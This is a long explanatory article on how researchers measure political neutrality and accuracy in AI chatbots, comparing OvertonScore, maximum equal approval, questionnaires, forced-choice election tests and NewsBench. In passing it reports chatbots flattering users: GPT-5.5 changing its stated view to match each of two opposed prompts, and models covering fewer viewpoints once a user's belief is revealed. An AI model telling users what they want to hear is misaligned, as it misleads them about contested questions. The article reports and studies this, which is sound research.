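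Each of the 1,208 participants answered three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. In the longer first version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that people approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

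One question was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. The project poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues shows 49 people who wanted strict rules, eight who wanted no regulation, and three who wanted regulation that took account of the economic cost. OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules, which satisfied only the 49 people who wanted them, and Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, which satisfied only the three who wanted the economic cost considered. Each model scored 0.33 because it covered one of the three viewpoints.

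The researchers therefore also calculate a weighted score, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On this score, o4-mini gets 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama gets 3/60, or 0.05. The example also shows that a moderate answer can leave out people's views. Llama's answer sounded balanced, but neither the people who opposed regulation nor those who wanted strict rules found their view in it.

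Across all 60 questions, the unweighted scores ran from 0.351 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. The ranking depended heavily on the subject. On the 15 political questions, which came from the Westwood study, o4-mini led with 0.360 and DeepSeek V3 came last with 0.220. On the other 45, which covered topics such as religion, family and work, DeepSeek V3 led with 0.492 and o4-mini was second from last. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered no viewpoint.

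Very few people held some of these viewpoints. About 60 participants answered each question. In the first version of the paper, the algorithm sorted those who answered the question on defunding the police into 17 groups, an average of three or four people each. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one of six viewpoints, and its weighted score of 0.017 implies that only one participant held that viewpoint. The unweighted score counts that person's view as much as a majority's. A low score may therefore mean that a chatbot ignored large groups, or that it missed fine distinctions between small ones.

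Repeating a survey for each new model is expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. It received each person's written view and that person's ratings of the seven other answers to the same question. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the language model added little. It did better at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human rankings, but its predictions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.226 to 0.329, enough to move that model from seventh place to second.

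The definition of a reasonable answer also matters for accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular view can therefore qualify without any evidence. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by choosing questions about values, but their list still includes "Does social media cause harm to young people?" and "Are there aliens?" Answers to these questions get credit for representing each group of participants, regardless of the evidence.

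*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a system can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. It proposes checking each view against a reference set of views that people support or regard as defensible. OvertonScore already gives no credit for a view that none of its participants hold. But this check tests only whether people support a view, not whether evidence does.

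### Maximum equal approval

Adding one group's perspective can also make an answer worse, since it may put off another group or leave the answer too long to read. The OvertonScore formula subtracts nothing for either problem. Stray and colleagues make this criticism and propose a measure that accounts for these trade-offs. They start from the view that the purpose of neutrality is to keep people who disagree willing to trust the same source.

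Jonathan Stray set out the idea a year earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stray defines a neutral answer as one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. He calls this "maximum equal approval".

The definition has two steps. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that the two sides give to answer y when the prompt is x. Some answers are plainly inferior, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other any less. Removing all of these leaves the Pareto frontier, written P(x). On the frontier, the only way to gain approval from one side is to lose some from the other. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

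y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

"Argmin" means the answer that makes the quantity as small as possible. Researchers could instead measure the gap as a ratio, or choose the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. In theory, if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, it slopes downwards and crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and all three rules select that point. Researchers can test only a handful of answers, so the rules could select different ones, but in this study they gave similar results.

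To try out the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 US policy issues and wrote a survey question for each that splits people into two sides, such as whether to tax corporations on their carbon emissions. They collected ten prompts per issue, ranging from strongly in favour of the policy to strongly against it, and adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts. One of the milder prompts against a policy is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

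Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers of up to about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers from five companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced answer that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length. The researchers varied which side came first.

The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer and the AI behind it, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the five-point scale to numbers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 for "neither". About 19 people read each answer, too few for a reliable score, so the results are averages over the ten prompts on an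 issue or over all 20 issues.

The table gives the averages across all issues. The last column shows the result of applying the frontier test to these rounded averages, to illustrate the method.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | yes |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | yes |
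| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | no |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | yes |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | no |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | yes |

Conservatives rated the balanced answer 0.68 and Grok's default answer 0.60, and liberals rated them 0.69 and 0.61. Both groups rated the balanced answer higher, so Grok's is not on the frontier and is excluded before gaps are compared. On the gap alone, the two answers would tie at 0.01.

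Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had the smallest gap on 12 of them. Grok's default reached the frontier on one issue. However, the balanced answer was only the best of the eight the researchers tried, and someone could probably write one that both sides would like better.

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which the researchers describe as high approval. On their scale, 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree" (0.75). The balanced answer's scores of 0.68 and 0.69 are closer to "agree". People who disagree about abortion or gun control can evidently accept the same short answer, but without much enthusiasm.

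### Lean, the cost of balance and charged prompts

Four of the five default answers got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. This fits the Westwood results, although those came from a different question about different models. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer almost as much as liberals did, which is evidence against the explanation that conservatives simply distrust AI and mark all of its answers down.

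Grok's average again hides differences between issues. Its default answers got more approval from the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and from the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These leans nearly cancel out in the average, but someone who asks only about deportation still gets an answer that leans conservative. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models' default answers got more approval from conservatives.

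Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue, which avoids treating politics as a contest between two parties. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal–conservative divide, so a test that sorted readers by party would put many of them on the wrong side of those two issues.

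A company might worry that users will abandon a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them. The study compared people's approval of an answer that argued their own side with their approval of a balanced one. Approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on each side, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these large drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side, such as a participant who rejected a balanced answer with the words "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

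The fairness ratings are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked people whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, people rated a balanced answer at most 2% lower than one that argued only for their own side. The researchers present this as good news for balance, but it also means that people found the one-sided answer about as fair as the balanced one. One person's fairness rating is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is fair. The method works only because it also asks people on the other side, who gave the same one-sided answers approval ratings below 0.5.

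Participants also approved less of answers to charged prompts than of answers to neutral ones. OpenAI found a similar pattern with its own grader and prompts, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one method. One possible cause is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of claims people make in open discussion, and finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user's belief is revealed. But participants in PARETO also saw the prompt, which a stranger had written. Some may have disliked a chatbot responding politely to a hostile question, and the study doesn't separate that reaction from the effect of worse answers.

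### Does approval from both sides favour the truth?

The main objection to this method is that people can approve of false statements. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect that seeking approval from both sides will push answers towards the facts. If an answer includes a misleading argument for one side, readers on the other side will approve of it less. To regain their approval, the chatbot has to replace the argument with a sound one. The researchers point to evidence that a similar partisan process works in crowdsourced fact-checking.

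They also doubt that disputes about facts are clearly separate from disputes about values. People who seem to disagree about a fact often disagree about which sources to trust.

The argument is plausible when one side recognises the falsehood. Suppose an answer about the carbon tax includes, as an argument against the tax, the claim that global warming is natural. Many supporters of the tax know that this is false and would mark the answer down, so it might score 0.72 with opponents and 0.45 with supporters. An answer that replaces the claim with a point about fuel bills might score 0.67 and 0.68, and would rank higher under the rule.

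The same pressure can also remove a true statement. Suppose a third answer makes the point about fuel bills and also says plainly that humans are causing the warming. Supporters give it 0.74, but some opponents resent the added statement, and the opponents' score falls to 0.60. Neither of the last two answers is better for both sides, so both can be on the frontier. The rule then picks the answer with the smaller gap, and that answer leaves out the cause of the warming. (All of these numbers are invented.) Approval ratings can show that a claim annoys one side, but not whether it does so because it is false or because it is unwelcome.

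The process would also miss an error that neither side notices, such as an invented statistic, since few people look up a number while filling in a survey. If both sides share a false belief, correcting it could even lower approval from both.

PARETO can't show how often any of this happens. Stray and colleagues deliberately kept to value questions and left the effect on factual accuracy to future research. Their seven statements cover approval, bias, fairness, inclusion, the quality of the summary, trust and future use, but not the answer's accuracy. Adding a statement about accuracy might not help much. The researchers cite earlier studies of news in which people's ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness rose and fell together, as if readers were reporting one general impression.

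The participants' written comments hint at the same thing. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments from people who liked an answer, and it found praise for factual accuracy in 26% of the comments on one-sided answers and 13% of those on balanced answers. The one-sided answers may have had room for more facts. But people who liked them may often have agreed with them already, and agreement can make an argument seem more accurate than it is.

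A direct test would use questions with well-established answers. Researchers could write several versions of each answer, some accurate and others with a false claim or an important fact left out, and see which gets the highest equal approval. Hall and colleagues planned related work on perceived slant, using questions where the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that readers might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

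### The hostile media effect

Psychologists have known for decades that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their own side. They call this the hostile media effect. It may help explain why left-wing and right-wing respondents saw opposite biases in the BBC.

The effect could distort all three measures, but it can't explain all of their results. In the Westwood study, it may partly explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but not why Democrats also saw a left-wing slant, because the effect would have led them to see a right-wing one. With OvertonScore, someone angry about the rest of an answer may rate it low for representation even though it states their view correctly.

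The effect is a problem for maximum equal approval because, as the case for one side gets stronger, readers on the other side are likely to see the answer as less fair. A chatbot could avoid offending either side by making both cases weak. Stray and colleagues reject deliberately weak arguments as unfair and want the strongest fair case for each side. They expect readers to give lower ratings to answers that argue their own position poorly, which would discourage chatbots from weakening both cases. Some participants did complain about generic talking points, but the study didn't compare strong and weak versions of the same argument.

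If hearing from opponents angers both sides equally, it lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if one side reacts more strongly, it can create a gap even when the answer is balanced. Suppose an answer gives equally good arguments for both sides of the gun control debate and scores 0.70 with one side and 0.60 with the other, only because the second side is angrier at hearing from its opponents. The rule would then favour an answer that weakened the first side's argument until the scores met. A group could gain influence over the chatbot's answers by being harder to please, and a campaign that understood the rule could tell its supporters to disapprove of everything.

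## Why do different tests disagree about the same chatbot?

Two groups tested Grok 4.3 in the summer of 2026 and came to different conclusions about its politics. In June, The Washington Post asked it short questions about US policy, and it gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones (The Decoder, *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). A few weeks later, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had it write essays, speeches and social media posts about Swedish politics, and it was more conservative than five other models on migration, crime and gender (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026).

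Results for OpenAI's models varied even more that year. One model gave only left-leaning answers 80% of the time, another wrote mostly neutral text, and a third named the Democrat in nearly every election where it picked a candidate. When researchers tested ChatGPT through users' own accounts, it almost never recommended a candidate. The tests used different model versions and different tasks, and the difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement.

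### Political questionnaires

Early studies gave chatbots the quizzes that people take to find out where they stand politically. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". The test places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

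In 2023, a widely reported paper used these statements to argue that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried the same statements on GPT-4. When they asked for its opinion directly, it refused on 52 of the 62 statements and gave a straight answer on only five. When they made it pick a multiple-choice option, it gave a straight answer about 80% of the time. They also pointed out that the paper had tested an older model, not ChatGPT, and that users don't normally ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires.

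Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to choose from its multiple-choice answers. Models gave substantively different answers without this constraint, and different answers again to open-ended questions. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrasing. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, later found that extra training could shift a model's score, and that politically neutral text shifted it no differently from political text. Reading neutral text wouldn't normally change a person's politics, so this result is a reason to doubt that the test measures the same thing in models as in people.

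*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models leaned the same way across many different questionnaires, so at least the direction may be reliable. But this agreement doesn't show that the lean carries over to other tasks, because questionnaires share a format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with 66 models. They leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, but their votes on real Swiss referendums were closest to those of two centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A questionnaire could easily make a habit like that look like an ideology, because the result would depend on which proposals it included.

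### Forced choice in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, the research and design studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. Both models could search the web. Convovo named a race in the prompt, asked for one candidate, and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

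Those percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts from Convovo's public data, which cover 479 races with three attempts at each.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Out of all answers, GPT named a Democrat in 75% and Grok named a Republican in 66%. Both are still very lopsided.

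However, a forced choice can turn a small preference into a large percentage. Suppose a model rates the Democrat slightly higher in every race, by 51 to 49. If it has to name one candidate, it will name the Democrat every time and score 100%, the same as a model that rates the Democrat far higher. GPT's 97% therefore shows that its preference was consistent, but not that it was strong.

The prompt also didn't include the voter's priorities, so the answers depended on values the models supplied. The district's partisan lean was a clue to what the voter might value, but the models' picks mostly didn't follow it. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

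Parikh thinks GPT's Democratic lean and Grok's Republican lean have different causes. At TechCrunch's request, he reran 30 races with search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. This is good evidence that its lean doesn't depend on what it finds online. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, so Parikh concluded that its lean came from its searches. This conclusion is weaker because the refusals don't show which candidate Grok would have preferred. The new prompt also changed two things at once. 林 makes this point about the full rerun, in which Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers couldn't read, which may have included instructions.

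The sources Grok uses evidently depend on the question. In the Convovo test, its searches often turned up conservative pages, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of answers, and posts from X in 41%. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used for that year's Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. The effect of a source can also differ between countries. In a Japanese study by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki, adding search results from X produced more left-leaning voting advice, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI).

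### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that Convovo had used a prompt that demanded a recommendation and had tested the API, which lets a program query a model directly, without the chat app. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions," a spokesperson told TechCrunch. Convovo's own results support part of this objection, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question.

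Other research gives reasons for caution about API tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts didn't reliably close the gap. None of the nine benchmarks measured political slant, so the study supports OpenAI's general point but doesn't show how much the interface affects slant.

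The result still matters despite this objection, because other companies build products on the API, and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards. Parikh also said that simple prompts later got around the apps' refusals, and that the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. This suggests that the preference is still there when the apps refuse to answer. But a test that requires a chatbot to name a candidate can't show whether that preference affects its answers to ordinary questions.

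### Thirty-word answers

The Washington Post asked six models about policies instead of candidates. It queried them through their APIs, without personalisation, and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The questions drew on the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, but the Post classified the arguments in each answer instead of asking the public which way the answer leaned.

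GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, still did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

These percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 questions, the number in the original study. If the Post also used 30, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini would differ by 22, which is much too large a gap to be due to sampling chance.

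The word limit matters because a second side costs space. Here is a 30-word answer to the question of whether the United States should tax carbon:

> Yes. A carbon tax makes polluters pay for damage they cause, cuts emissions cheaply, and encourages clean technology. Returning the revenue to households would protect poorer families from higher costs.

And here is another, also 30 words long:

> Supporters say it cuts emissions cheaply by making polluters pay. Opponents say it raises fuel bills, hurts industry and achieves little unless other countries act. It depends on your priorities.

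The second answer covers both sides but drops the point about returning the revenue, which is the best reply to the worry about fuel bills. It also doesn't give the yes or no that the question seems to ask for. In 30 words, a model has to choose between a direct answer with reasons and a survey with almost none, while in 300 it could do both. Suppose a model normally writes 270 words for the tax and 30 against it. Under the Post's method, that answer would presumably count as giving both sides. If the answer were cut to 30 words in the same proportions, only three would be left for the case against, and the model may well leave it out.

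A strict limit can therefore make a model look more one-sided than it is in normal use. But the limit doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 nearly always kept the left-leaning side, and Gemini's results show that a model can still give a balanced answer under it. The test is best read as a measure of what a model prioritizes when it can't include everything. That is more relevant to short replies, such as those from a voice assistant, than to the long answers most chatbots give by default.

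Gemini's score also depended on the test counting any second side as an improvement. Only Gemini gave an argument for the United States using its military to conquer new territory, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault.

### Writing tasks in Swedish

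Bruinsma and colleagues, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, wanted a test closer to what people ask chatbots for. They took 97 policy proposals from online guides that match Swedish voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, and wrote neutral, supportive and opposing versions of each prompt. That made 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 across all six. Like the Post and Convovo, they used an API, but they allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, many times the Post's limit.

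Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text on a five-point scale, from only favourable to the proposal (+2), through neutral (0), to only opposed (−2). A model's position on an issue is its average over the neutral prompts, without refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, 11 of Grok's texts scored +2, one scored +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2:

position = (2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

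The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also scored far higher than the others on support for making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03).

OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues, more than any other model. Only weeks earlier, the Post had found GPT-5.5 the most one-sided of the six models it tested. The language, topics and exact version all differed, so the word limit can't explain the whole difference, but a limit too short for both sides has the largest effect on a model that usually presents both.

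Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that most of the six chatbots ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

One reason not to read much into the "middle" is that models may simply write in favour of whatever the prompt proposes, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites one side. No model wrote mostly against any proposal on the neutral prompts. The five models other than Grok even averaged +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although they also favoured a third legal gender. Since some proposals come from the left and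 others from the right, a model that supported all of them would score somewhere in the middle without being moderate on any of them.

The other reason is how the researchers calculated the distance to each party. They scored the parties' positions as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero, and averaged the gap between model and party over 97 issues. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be 1 point from a party that answered every question mildly and 2 points from one that answered every question strongly, whichever side each party was on. A neutral model is therefore closest to the party with the mildest answers, and how mildly a party answers may have little to do with its politics.

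The grader also adds some uncertainty, because the researchers hadn't finished the human check of a 540-text sample. The findings about Grok are more secure, since they compare models on the same prompts with the same grader. They also help explain the disagreement over Grok's politics. Bruinsma and colleagues found Grok conservative relative to other models on particular issues, while the Post counted the direction of its answers across a whole set. Even in the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights.

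The political centre also differs from country to country. The same text in favour of public healthcare could count as mainstream in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an earlier study of US issues with a similar design, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

### Real accounts and personalisation

Unlike these tests, the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT included users' histories, because participants sent the questions from their own accounts. The participants were in five states with competitive Senate races, and they sent each question four times in the last days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

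The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT doesn't give exactly the same answer twice. If one answer with memory and one without it differed in slant, the difference might be chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the normal variation:

memory effect = (average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without) − (average gap between two answers without memory)

Answers changed by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the graders' seven-point scale, counting changes in either direction. The shift towards the user's own party was similarly small.

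Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and the graders rated it −3, the most pro-Democratic score possible. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Personalisation moved that answer towards the user's party, which made it more neutral by the graders' standard.

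In the Princeton team's test, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only two of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The users asked whom to vote for, as Convovo did, but they also gave a priority, such as the cost of living, and didn't forbid the chatbot to hedge. Less than two weeks earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol had named a Democrat in 75% of its answers to Convovo. Both results can be correct, because the Princeton team measured how ChatGPT answers when it is allowed to hedge, and Convovo measured how an OpenAI model answers when it is told not to.

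Recruiting people with real accounts is slow and expensive, and 160 people using one chatbot is a small sample. The project calls its analysis preliminary.

A cheaper method is to invent the users. In an MIT study covered by Fortune (2025), statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed models' answers to varying degrees. Hall and Miyazaki's Japanese study used 36,300 invented voter profiles, according to Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Free Systems). Inventing users lets researchers vary one trait at a time, but a declared party is a much blunter signal than months of conversations about work and family.

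Asking chatbots to advise invented voters can also reveal unequal treatment of parties. In University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues created voter profiles from Danish candidates' questionnaire answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, but the models recommended Liberal Alliance, another party of the right, disproportionately often. The models' own answers to the questionnaire had placed them at the centre or left of it, which would not have predicted this pattern.

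### What each design can and can't show

| Design | Example | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | Political Compass Test | Which fixed options a model picks | How it handles open questions, or whether its position survives rewording |
| Forced choice of candidate | Convovo | The direction and consistency of a preference when the prompt forbids hedging | How strong the preference is, or what the chat app says by default |
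| Thirty-word answers | Washington Post | Which arguments a model puts first when space is short | Whether a longer answer would include the other side |
| Realistic writing tasks | Bruinsma and colleagues | The stance of longer texts across many issues and formats | Whether a middling average reflects balance or a habit of agreeing, or how a user's history changes the text |
| Real accounts | Algorithms+Elections Project | What users see, and how memory changes it | Which remembered details caused a change, or whether other chatbots behave alike |
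| Invented voters | University of Copenhagen | How advice changes with stated views | How a chatbot treats someone it has learned about over months |

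## Do neutrality scores and accuracy scores come apart?

Results change with the task, the length of the answer and the settings, so comparing a chatbot's neutrality score from one test with its accuracy score from another is unreliable. It is better to score the same answers on both measures, as the evaluation company Forum AI did for four leading models in May 2026. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate answers but came third for neutrality. Claude Opus 4.7 came second for neutrality, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim.

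So a chatbot can score high on one measure and low on the other. It is harder to say how closely the two scores are related in general, partly because of how evaluators measure accuracy.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that several later tests follow. An evaluator splits the answer into "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and now has the world's highest rate" contains two, and the first could be right while the second is out of date. The evaluator then checks each one against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia:

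score of an answer = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the answer)

A model's score is its average over the prompts it doesn't refuse. Min and colleagues scored biographies this way, and the ChatGPT of the time got 58.3%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automated version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model search the web for evidence on each fact.

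The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly fit these assumptions, and they warn that the method isn't suitable for facts that are nuanced or debatable. Answers about politics contain many such facts. Equal weighting is also a problem in these answers. If an answer about the climate makes 20 claims, wrongly denying that humans are causing the warming lowers its score by 5 percentage points, the same as getting the year of a treaty wrong.

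The score measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right, but not recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession after her father's marriage was annulled.

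### How NewsBench scores each answer

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method and tested neutrality separately. The team includes Andrew Hall, who worked on the study of perceived slant, and Jillian Fisher, who argued that true neutrality is impossible. Forum AI's chief executive is Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

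The researchers collected 3,135 prompts. About half came from places where people discuss politics online, such as Reddit. Experts wrote another quarter to probe known weaknesses, and the rest were synthetic prompts that filled gaps. About a third of the prompts concerned current events. The researchers sent every prompt to four models through their APIs, with web search available and reasoning effort set to high.

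Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former officials set the standards for judging the answers. Specialists then applied those standards to sample answers, and the researchers adjusted AI judges to match the specialists' verdicts as closely as possible. Each measure has its own judge.

To score accuracy, a model extracts every checkable claim from an answer, and a filter removes claims that are vague, combine several assertions or distort the original answer. The judge looks for evidence on each remaining claim, searching online if necessary, and considers the answer's date. An answer passes if none of its claims is false.

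To score neutrality, the judge first sorts the prompt by type, because a fair response to one type can be unfair to another. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes some of the rules. If a user asks for an argument for one side, a neutral chatbot writes it, and refusing counts as a failure. If the prompt contains a false premise or a slur, the chatbot should correct it without going too far the other way. Questions about what a government should do call for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. The judge uses a flowchart to decide whether the answer is "approximately neutral", and a second judge labels the failures as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, in US terms.

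### The results

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% | 4.9 times more often left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% | 12.7 times more often left |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% | 15.5 times more often left |
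| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% | 4.2 times more often right |

Neutrality and accuracy scores differ most clearly in how they rank GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 32 percentage points higher than Claude's on the accuracy test but 7 points lower on the neutrality test. Each model gave more than 3,000 answers, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

Examples in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* show that an answer can fail on neutrality for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, and vice versa. Given the paired prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy", GPT-5.5 changed its view to match each prompt, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. An answer could do either without getting any facts wrong. Claude made a factual error that favours neither party when it attributed two of Adelita Grijalva's quotes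 about campaign strategy to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier.

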